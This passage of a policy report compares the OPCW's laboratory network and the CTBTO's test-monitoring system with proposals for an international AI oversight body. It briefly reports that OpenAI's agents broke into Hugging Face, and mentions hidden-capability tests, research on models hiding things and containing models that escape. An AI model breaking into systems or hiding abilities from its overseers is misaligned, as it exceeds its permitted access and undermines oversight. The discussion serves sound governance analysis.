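The samples in the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, contained seven chemicals, including breakdown products of mustard gas and the nerve agent soman. The OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 graded laboratories earned an A by proving that all seven were present. Eight proved six and got a B, three got a C, and two got a D. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not prove any of them. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause in writing before it can take another test.

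The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out what a laboratory must do to keep its designation. It must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its latest three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. It must normally take a test every calendar year. If it falls short, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, up from 24 in 21 countries four years earlier. Four of the 29 were suspended, and the recent grades of laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania were below the standard. The OPCW tests laboratories separately for blood and other biomedical samples, which are harder to analyse.

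The laboratories also help run the tests. South Korean chemists prepared the samples for the 58th test and Spanish chemists evaluated the reports. For the biomedical test of 2026, the OPCW (2025) chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military one to help evaluate the results. This lets a small secretariat cheaply check the work of much larger institutions. However, the tests measure only skill, so a laboratory with perfect grades could still lie about a sample from a real attack. The main protection against that is sending each sample to more than one country.

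### Advisers, a new laboratory and a seven-year limit

The OPCW relies on its Scientific Advisory Board, 25 independent experts appointed by the Director-General, for warnings about new science. They advise between meetings of governments and report on scientific developments before each five-yearly review of the Convention. They can ask for a temporary working group on a particular subject. The Board has little money of its own, and in January 2026 the OPCW asked governments for voluntary contributions to its trust fund.

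In 2023 the OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology outside The Hague to replace an older, smaller laboratory. It cost about €34 million, mostly from voluntary contributions. Staff there prepare proficiency tests, maintain the database and train inspectors. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an October 2026 invitation for African scientists to take up a research fellowship there on analysing biotoxins, poisons produced by living things. The OPCW therefore does some research of its own, on detecting poisons rather than inventing them.

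Most of the OPCW's professional staff may stay for only seven years. Governments adopted the rule in 1999 and have made exceptions to it ever since. In the OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006), they let the Director-General keep some people longer "as a one-time measure", and they used the same words in 2011 when they extended the exception to 2016. The rule hurt the inspectorate in 2023. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the limit that year, 21 of them team leaders, and the pandemic had left their junior colleagues short of experience. The OPCW may rehire former inspectors for up to three years, but they may fill no more than a fifth of inspectors' posts.

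Many governments wanted to let other former staff return as well. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) records that some delegations refused because they feared that rehiring would put under-represented regions at a further disadvantage. They partly gave way in March 2025, when the OPCW (2025) allowed returning staff to fill up to 20 posts at a time, each for one more term of seven years.

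The loss of experience matters more as old weapons disappear. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, so new inspectors will have few chances to handle chemical munitions. Increasingly, the people with long practical experience of nerve agents will work in national defence laboratories.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly at the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in Moscow. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked there, revealed the programme in a Russian newspaper in September 1992, four months before governments began signing the Convention. The Russian authorities arrested him and later dropped the case. The Convention's schedules did not mention Novichoks, even after Mirzayanov published what he said were their chemical structures in a 2008 memoir.

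In its 2012 report to member governments, the Scientific Advisory Board wrote that it had insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties of Novichoks. Some of those governments had plenty of information. German media reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s, had it analysed in Sweden and told close allies the results. In 2009, according to a cable that WikiLeaks later published, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book, presumably because it feared that attention would help others to make the poison. Iranian chemists, by contrast, published reference patterns in 2016 for five related compounds they had made in tiny amounts, and the data went into the OPCW's database.

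On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury. Porton Down, the British defence laboratory a few miles away, analysed the poison. Eight days after the attack the Prime Minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it was a Novichok. Britain has not published the details of the analysis, but Porton Down must have had reference data for the agent or been able to make it. The inspectorate had already designated the laboratory before the attack. Dstl, the agency that runs Porton Down, calls that status a "critical UK sovereign capability" in *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025).

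Britain then asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team took blood from three victims, collected samples around Salisbury, and received portions of the British samples. The Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, said four laboratories had tested the samples and all agreed. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the designated laboratories had confirmed the British identification, and that the poison was very pure. It named the chemical only in a confidential report to governments and did not say who had made it.

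Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different chemical, an incapacitating agent called BZ. The OPCW explained that its own staff had put an ingredient of BZ into a control sample. Someone had evidently leaked a confidential result, and Lavrov had presented the chemical from the control sample as evidence.

The 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury led to the first change to the Convention's schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed further chemicals. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus, and the change took effect in June 2020. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, a German military laboratory identified a Novichok, and laboratories in France and Sweden reached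 the same result. The OPCW's designated laboratories found that the chemical resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list.

Mirzayanov disclosed the Novichoks before the OPCW existed, but the Board had no independent way to check his claims. An international laboratory with a mandate to study agents could have made a few milligrams of the published compounds, measured their toxicity, and told the Board whether he was right. It would also have given inspectors reference data years before the Salisbury poisonings.

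Research by the inspectorate itself would not have solved every problem. Schedules are public, so adding a poison to one tells everyone which chemical is worth making, and governments that kept quiet for this reason would probably have opposed an early listing. A listing would not have stopped the attackers either, since they were already breaking the Convention. After the attack, the existing system identified the poison within days, and two years later it identified an unlisted relative. A network of national laboratories seems to be good at identifying a poison after an attack but poor at warning about it beforehand, because the governments that own the laboratories decide when to share what they know.

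### Artificial intelligence and new poisons

In 2025 a temporary working group of 15 experts studied AI for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The group reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools can already plan how to make a chemical, working backwards from the finished molecule to its ingredients, and can predict how toxic it will be. It warned that the same tools could let people design harmful chemicals faster and with less skill. It also expected automated laboratories, which clients can operate remotely, to change the signs by which inspectors recognize suspicious work.

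Some of their 16 recommendations would save time, such as using software to check governments' declarations for inconsistencies. To build expertise, they also advised the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, and to hold workshops with the designated laboratories to find AI models that help interpret chemical data.

They also suggested that the Secretariat use AI to map the chemicals that resemble known weapons, look for ways to make such weapons from unlisted ingredients, and predict each chemical's toxicity, stability and mass-spectrometry pattern. This would bring the OPCW closer to research on agents than it has been before, though only on a computer. It is aimed at the gap that Novichoks exposed, since a predicted pattern might let an inspector recognize an agent that no friendly laboratory had ever made. Someone would still have to make some of the chemicals to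 check the predictions, and the national laboratories are the ones equipped to do it. The OPCW would also have to guard the map, because it could help someone develop a new chemical weapon.

Biotoxins have followed the same course as Novichoks. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Russia "highly likely" used epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, to poison Navalny in 2024. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either, and European governments announced the finding before the OPCW did. Early in 2026 the OPCW finished a second trial test for laboratories that analyse biotoxins, awarding 21 A's, three B's and two D's (OPCW, 2026). That October Britain backed a proposal for a permanent network of such laboratories.

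### What critics object to

More than 20 of the 29 designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research organizations. One American laboratory is part of the Army's chemical and biological defence centre in Maryland, where soldiers will also train (Rodeheaver, 2026, *Army Organizations Sign Agreement Providing Hands-On Laboratory Experience to Soldiers*). Few civilian employers need people who can handle nerve agents every day. If governments lost interest in defending their troops against chemical weapons, the OPCW would lose most of the laboratories it depends on, and its own centre could not replace them.

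Poorer countries play little part in the network. No African laboratory was on the March 2026 list, although laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa earned B's in the latest test. The OPCW pairs less experienced laboratories with established ones for training, but designation takes years of investment.

Russia distrusted the 2018 investigation of the Salisbury attack and wanted a joint one, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down by 15 to 6, with 17 abstentions. Because the OPCW does not say which laboratories it used, an accused government can always suggest that they were its rivals' laboratories. But not all the designated laboratories are Western. Russia and China each have two and Iran has one, and all five earned an A in the 58th test.

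One of the Russian laboratories belongs to the institute that developed the Novichoks. The European Union imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020 over the poisoning of Navalny, but its laboratory remains designated and earned an A in every OPCW test it took between 2023 and 2025. The tests show that its chemists can identify nerve agents, but not whether others at the institute are making them. The same difficulty arises everywhere because the Convention allows protective research, and making a new agent to test a gas mask involves much the same chemistry as making one to use as a weapon.

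An international AI body could run similar proficiency tests on AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It could give each institute a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which institutes find it. This would take far less compute than training a frontier model. But an institute that found a new danger in a real model might have its own reasons to keep quiet, just as several governments kept quiet about Novichoks.

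## How the test-ban organization runs its own monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not. Meanwhile, the signatories pay for a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has spent almost 30 years building the treaty's system for detecting explosions. Most people call the commission the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the body it is supposed to become. Lassina Zerbo, its former head, told EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that the commission was basically operating the network as if the treaty were in force.

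Like the OPCW, the CTBTO uses outside laboratories, but most of its information comes from instruments that send data directly to Vienna day and night. It is fairly small, with 325 staff, 103 of them in the data centre division, and a 2026 budget of about $139 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### The stations

Seismic stations record the waves that an underground explosion sends through the ground. An explosion in the sea makes sound that travels thousands of kilometres through water, so 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans. Infrasound stations record air waves too low for people to hear. These instruments can show that something exploded. Radionuclide stations pump air through filters to collect radioactive dust, which can show that the explosion was nuclear. Half of them are also meant to catch radioactive xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with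 anything and so can seep out through rock that traps the dust.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic (send data continuously) | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic (send data on request) | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Fourteen of the 16 planned radionuclide laboratories were also certified, bringing the total to 307 working facilities out of 337. Noble-gas equipment is less complete, with 26 of 40 systems certified. In 2026 engineers repaired a broken undersea cable, which gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

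The CTBTO sets the technical standards and pays for most of the upkeep, but local institutions run the stations. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, for example, installed an infrasound station in Antarctica, which the CTBTO certified on 5 October 2026 (Alaska Native News, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*). The university operates 21 other stations.

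### From raw signal to analysts' bulletin

The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how the organization's International Data Centre in Vienna first processes data automatically. Computers search each station's record for signals that stand out from the background and note their time, size and direction. A second program works out which signals came from the same event and uses their arrival times to estimate where and when it happened. The first list of events is ready within an hour. The computers then request data from auxiliary stations near those events and produce better lists after four and six hours. Elsewhere, the CTBTO gives slower timings of two, six and twelve hours.

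Human analysts then check every event on the third list. They delete false events, correct locations and search for events the computers missed, and usually publish a reviewed bulletin some days later. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* that about 20 per cent of the events in the analysts' initial bulletin were missing from the automatic list. Qorbani counts about 760,000 events in 25 years of reviewed bulletins, or more than 80 a day.

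Nearly all of these are earthquakes or mine blasts, and a final program tries to screen out the natural ones. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, which makes strong compression waves (P-waves). An earthquake happens when rock slips sideways along a fault, which makes stronger shear waves (S-waves). A South Korean station recorded both patterns from the same region, the first from North Korea's 2006 test and the second from a 2002 earthquake. Depth also helps identify earthquakes, because many begin deeper than anyone can drill to set off a bomb.

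Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the data centre, expect the program to identify about 32 per cent of events as natural. Another 35 per cent are below magnitude 3.5, so the program does not consider them, and it has too little data on 19 per cent. The remaining 14 per cent do not look natural, which would be roughly 4,000 events a year. Governments have to decide which of these deserve attention, because the treaty leaves the final judgement to its members.

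### North Korea's test of February 2013

On 12 February 2013 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country, where it had also tested bombs in 2006 and 2009. The CTBTO recorded the event at 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations. Governments received the first automatic estimate in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Analysts put the magnitude at 4.9 and located it to within roughly ten kilometres. The treaty lets inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so the location would have been precise enough to start an inspection if the treaty had been in force.

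The CTBTO does not publish yields, so other people had to estimate how powerful the bomb was. One common formula, from the old Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes of TNT)

A magnitude of 4.9 gives a yield of about 4 kilotonnes. The US Geological Survey measured 5.1, which gives more than 7, so a difference of 0.2 in magnitude nearly doubles the estimate. The formula also assumes a certain kind of rock and a normal depth, and a deeper explosion makes weaker waves for the same yield. South Korea's defence ministry estimated 6 to 7 kilotonnes, and a German government institute estimated 14.

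Nobody had any radioactive evidence of the test until early April, when the station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two forms of xenon, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Xenon-133 decays about twice as fast, so the ratio between them shows roughly how long ago fission produced them. The ratio indicated more than 50 days, consistent with the test 55 days earlier. The CTBTO also traced the winds backwards and found that the gas could have come from Punggye-ri.

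Nuclear reactors make the same gases, so this was strong evidence but not proof. The short-lived forms of xenon had decayed by then. They might have shown whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, and outsiders still do not know which it was. The xenon may have leaked only when workers opened a tunnel. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test, so a country that seals its tunnel well may leave only seismic evidence.

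### Why bomb designs matter so little

The CTBTO has recorded all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to its *International Monitoring System Map*. It did so without knowing how any of the bombs worked. The last one, in September 2017, which North Korea called a hydrogen bomb, was more than ten times as powerful as the 2013 device but produced the same kinds of waves.

A bomb releases its energy within about a millionth of a second whatever its design, and the surrounding rock responds to the amount of energy and the speed of its release. All known nuclear weapons also begin with fission, which produces xenon. A better design may use less plutonium or fit on a smaller missile, but the seismic and radioactive signals stay much the same, so methods that detected tests in the 1990s still work. The treaty also bans all nuclear explosions, so nobody has to redraw the line between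 safe and dangerous work when designs improve. The need to redraw that line was one of the main reasons the 1946 consultants gave for bomb research.

As a result, the CTBTO needs seismologists, software engineers and people who can measure tiny amounts of radioactivity, and universities and earthquake services train plenty of them. It doesn't need weapons designers, and it can publish most of its methods without helping anyone build a bomb.

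Weapons knowledge helps in judging how much an undetected test would matter. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) cites a 2012 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences judged that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, and that tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help a country improve or validate more advanced designs. The CTBTO cannot make that judgement from its instruments' data, and governments that have tested weapons know the most about it.

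An international AI body would have no signal comparable to a seismic wave. A large data centre can be detected by its electricity use, but a model that becomes able to do something dangerous produces nothing measurable outside the building.

### How the CTBTO keeps up

The CTBTO opens much of its technical work to outsiders. Its science conference in September 2025 drew more than 2,100 participants, with 111 talks and 526 posters, and a geophysics journal publishes papers from the conference series. Academic institutions can get some of the monitoring data free and use them to study whales and the climate as well as explosions. The scheme is quite small, with 60 users in 13 countries at the end of 2025. Governments also contribute software. Norway's data centre, NORSAR, supplied a tool that tracks the smallest explosion the network could detect at any moment, and the United States provided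 a new program for analysts, which 25 countries helped test.

The most important recent change also came from outside. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, developed a program called NET-VISA. It compares possible explanations of the day's signals by calculating how probable each one makes both the signals that stations recorded and the absence of signals at other stations. Its first results appeared in 2010, and in 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group accepted it as the starting point for the analysts' work. Earthquakes and explosions did not change during those 15 years, but AI changes quickly, so an organization monitoring it would have serious trouble if it took that long to adopt a better program.

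The CTBTO also practises inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts gathered in Namibia to search for signs of an imaginary test. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes it as the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The organizers planted evidence but no nuclear material. They divided the participants into an inspection team, an inspected country and the countries requesting the inspection. Inspectors also need equipment that nobody else has much reason to build. The CTBTO has ordered a prototype that measures argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock.

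### Lop Nur and the 500-tonne threshold

On 6 February 2026 a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. China called the claim groundless.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day China allegedly held one. Eleven days later he added that they had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places them well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. According to the second statement (CTBTO 2026), the network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far too small for anyone to be confident of their cause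 from these data alone.

Another American official put the alleged test's magnitude at 2.75. The formula above gives a yield of about five tonnes, although it is least reliable for explosions this small. According to the National Academy report, decoupling in hard rock might make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller than it was. A test that appeared to be five tonnes could therefore have been 100 to 200 tonnes, roughly what the Americans alleged. This makes the accusation possible but does not confirm it. NORSAR saw strong P-waves, which fit an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same, and only one good station had recorded the event. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Connecticut Public, 2026). Satellite pictures did not settle the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear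 Test at Lop Nur*.

National systems can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes in places they watch closely. Liang cites two experts connected with the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that recordings of past explosions could help detect new ones of a few tonnes at known test sites. The method compares a new signal with an old one from the same spot, so it can find a match weaker than the noise. It also works on the CTBTO's own data. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that it can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, and that in earlier trials it added 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the bulletin's criteria. When he applied it to the three days around the alleged test, he found 30 events near Lop Nur. Most were probably mine blasts, but analysts have not checked them.

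Governments can also combine seismic data with information from satellites and spies, and a few can run experiments that the CTBTO could hardly afford. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, which maintains US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said it takes nuclear expertise to detect nuclear activities, according to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*. He is right about judging small or hidden tests, but this experiment used ordinary explosives and radioactive tracers, and an international body could in principle do the same.

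In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Floyd told Chernenko that the network's original goal was to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes and that the threshold should keep falling, but that the network would never detect explosions close to zero. The treaty has other measures for these, including inspections, but none is available until it enters into force.

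### Silent stations and staff who leave

The network depends on the countries that host its stations. In August 2019 an accident during a Russian weapons test killed several people and released radiation near the White Sea. Within days four Russian radionuclide stations had stopped sending data, and a Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. Neighbouring countries can fill most gaps in the seismic record, but when a radionuclide station is offline, wind may carry radioactive gas past the only station that would have detected it. Floyd told Chernenko in 2026 that Russia was operating its stations and sending their data to Vienna.

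More stations probably fail because of old equipment and lack of money. Host countries are supposed to pay for auxiliary seismic stations, but some poorer countries cannot. Much of the equipment is near the end of its life, and members had paid only about 84 per cent of their 2025 contributions by the end of the year, down from about 95 per cent in 2024.

The CTBTO also normally limits professional staff to seven years, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. The limit probably does the most harm among analysts, who learn by experience what a normal day looks like in each region. But a seismologist who leaves can find similar work elsewhere, and a new one already knows most of the physics.

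### Testing in 2026

By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026). It still needs ratification by nine countries: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. Countries have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, and only North Korea has done so this century.

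That restraint is weaker than it was. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A year later Washington had still not made clear whether this meant nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could lead to others. The network would almost certainly detect a test of ordinary size by any of these countries, but the CTBTO could not stop it or send inspectors.

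## Proposals for an international AI body that does research

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO all employ scientists, but none of them does research on the weapons it exists to control. Proposals for an international AI body vary more widely, from a single laboratory that would build the most advanced models while everyone else was forbidden to, to a panel that would only review other people's research. By late November 2026 governments had set up a panel of the second kind, but no international AI body with a laboratory or a right to inspect.

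### One laboratory for the most advanced models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the proposal closest to the 1946 plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper proposes that member states ban advanced AI development everywhere except in one jointly owned, highly secure laboratory, and enforce the ban by capping the compute anyone else could use to train a model. Companies could still make narrow models, which do one kind of task, and the members would share the benefits of whatever the consortium built.

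As in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an international monopoly would do the dangerous work and others would do the rest. But the consortium's laboratory would exist to build the dangerous technology itself, whereas the Authority's explosives laboratories were meant mainly to find out where the danger began. The hope is that one careful developer would build it more safely than several hurried ones. If the laboratory made a serious mistake, however, there would be no other laboratory at the same level to notice it.

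Hausenloy and his co-authors said they were not addressing the politics of the ban or the laws it would need. They offered the consortium as a picture of where governments might end up. They also had no ready answer for how the laboratory would reach the technical frontier when private companies hold most of the knowledge.

Miotti returned to the idea a year later with other co-authors in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposed a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. A separate commission would set and enforce limits on AI. Separating research from control gives up the overlap that the 1946 consultants wanted, but it keeps the laboratory from judging its own safety.

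### A joint laboratory beside the companies

Others want governments to build a joint laboratory without closing the private ones. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries have shared the cost of particle accelerators since 1954. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European-led version that would work on making advanced AI trustworthy. A month later Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the comparison for planned very large European data centres that researchers and companies would share. These would provide compute but have no research programme of their own, so the term now refers to quite different things.

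CERN is an odd model for an overseer. It has no regulatory role, its founding convention rules out military work, and it has to make its results generally available, whereas a laboratory that studied the most capable AI models could hardly publish everything. The laboratory's staff would learn what a developer learns, which is the benefit the 1946 consultants expected from running plants, but it would still need a link to an agency with the right to act on its findings. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and the person most associated with the idea of a CERN for AGI, seems to accept this. In early 2025 he said that such a body would need a partner like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

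MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that CERN is the wrong precedent because people will use AGI mostly for commercial purposes. They preferred Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. Members invested in proportion to their use of the system and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American member company, began with a 61 per cent share, which fell as other countries used the satellites more. Private contractors built the hardware, beginning with Hughes Aircraft. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, so competition was possible but awkward.

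Intelsat is a precedent for the United States sharing control of a strategically important technology while it kept the largest vote and its companies kept the contracts. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. That rival network did little harm, but a rival AGI project is what most advocates of a joint laboratory want to avoid. Intelsat also had no duty to police anyone. An AI body set up like Intelsat would earn money from its models, which would give it reasons both to stay at the technical frontier and to play down the models' faults.

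*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible international bodies by what they would do. One of them, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", would be a partnership between governments and companies to develop advanced systems, or buy access to them, for countries that would otherwise go without. Its aim is fairness more than oversight, and Ho and colleagues warn that it could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

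### Inspectors with technical staff

The proposal politicians mention most often is an "IAEA for AI". It owes much of its fame to an essay that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published on 22 May 2023. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*, they wanted an international authority to inspect the most capable systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects could work freely below a capability threshold, and governments would decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three also suggested that tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find projects to inspect.

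Testing for compliance takes skilled people, but the essay did not propose a laboratory for them. It left research on how to make such systems safe to OpenAI and others. The agency would have checked companies against standards that rested largely on the companies' own research, and the essay proposed that companies start by drawing up the list of requirements themselves. This is close to the inspectorate the 1946 consultants rejected, except that the inspectors would examine the AI systems as well as the companies' facilities.

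Altman returned to the idea in October 2026, at a staff meeting whose contents leaked. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he presented three proposals the industry had discussed. One was a body like the IAEA. Another, which he named after Hassabis, would merge the leading laboratories or pool their output in a single consortium. In the third, one company builds an AI that can improve itself and uses its profits to cut every rival off from chips. He named that one after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, and called it "terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly favoured the IAEA model but told staff that OpenAI could not let itself lose ground to competitors.

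The agency described in Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much compute the world uses. Controlling compute would go well beyond the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA counts nuclear material but does not ration it. OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support. Altman's talk to his staff does not commit the company, and the leaked accounts of the talk do not cover who would train the auditors or whether they would do any research.

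### Research on safety and verification only

An international body could also do research but exclude work that makes models more capable. Ho and colleagues called this an "AI Safety Project". Governments would bring together leading researchers, give them compute and access to companies' models, and have them work on questions such as how to tell whether a model is hiding something. These findings would help every developer, so each company has some reason to leave the work to others. A joint project would avoid that problem.

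Ho and colleagues acknowledged that companies might refuse the Safety Project access to their best models because of the risk of theft, and that safety research probably goes better close to the people building the systems. Hiring the best safety researchers away from the companies could also leave the companies' own models less safe. Still, the project would teach its staff much of what an overseer needs to know. It would do for AI roughly what detection research has done for the IAEA, except that it could study a frontier model only if someone gave it access.

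Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that several non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral supervision, prepare defences in case somebody loses control of a powerful AI or turns one against the public. Stopping a very capable system may require a similar one, so the laboratories would have to build advanced models, or at least obtain them. This blurs the boundary between safety research and capability research in practice.

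The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes a stricter view. In November 2025 four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Large groups of AI chips would have to be kept in declared places where inspectors could check their use.

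The draft also bans some research, such as work on getting more capability from the same compute. The 1946 argument was that an overseer needs research because the line between safe and dangerous work keeps moving. Scher and his co-authors want to slow that movement, which would reduce the research an overseer needs. A technical body could then keep up by studying verification and adjusting the thresholds when necessary.

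The treaty's inspectors could find chips much more easily than research into new methods. A handful of people could look for a more efficient training method with a small number of ordinary computers, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence to catch them. If the inspectors failed, the coalition would be enforcing a threshold that no longer served its purpose, and few of its own people would understand the secret method. Scher and his co-authors acknowledged that progress in AI methods could weaken the agreement, and that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

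### Bodies that set standards or collect evidence

The only body that governments have created under the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses existing research and does no experiments. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, and its 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its first brief, issued on 21 September, warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The panel resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. It can warn governments only about what somebody has published or chosen to tell it, and companies publish less about their newest models than about older ones. UN Secretary-General António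 Guterres has asked experts at AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body of their own, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. The companies are modeling the body on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

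*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the fullest description of the proposed authority. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, make the companies' voluntary promises definite, and certify independent auditors. The planners disagree about whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but several of the planners doubt that it has the resources for the harder work. Testing models would require the new authority to have a technical staff, and it would then resemble an inspection agency owned by the companies it inspects.

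The proposed body is American and private, and is international only in that its members sell their models around the world. The proposal was made partly because Washington would not go further. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

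On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body with a narrower job. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking, and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. The scientists wanted these systems cut off from outside networks at first and placed under independent oversight. The body could keep the register without a frontier laboratory, but to write good containment standards it would need to know how models escape, and the companies that run the models learn that first.

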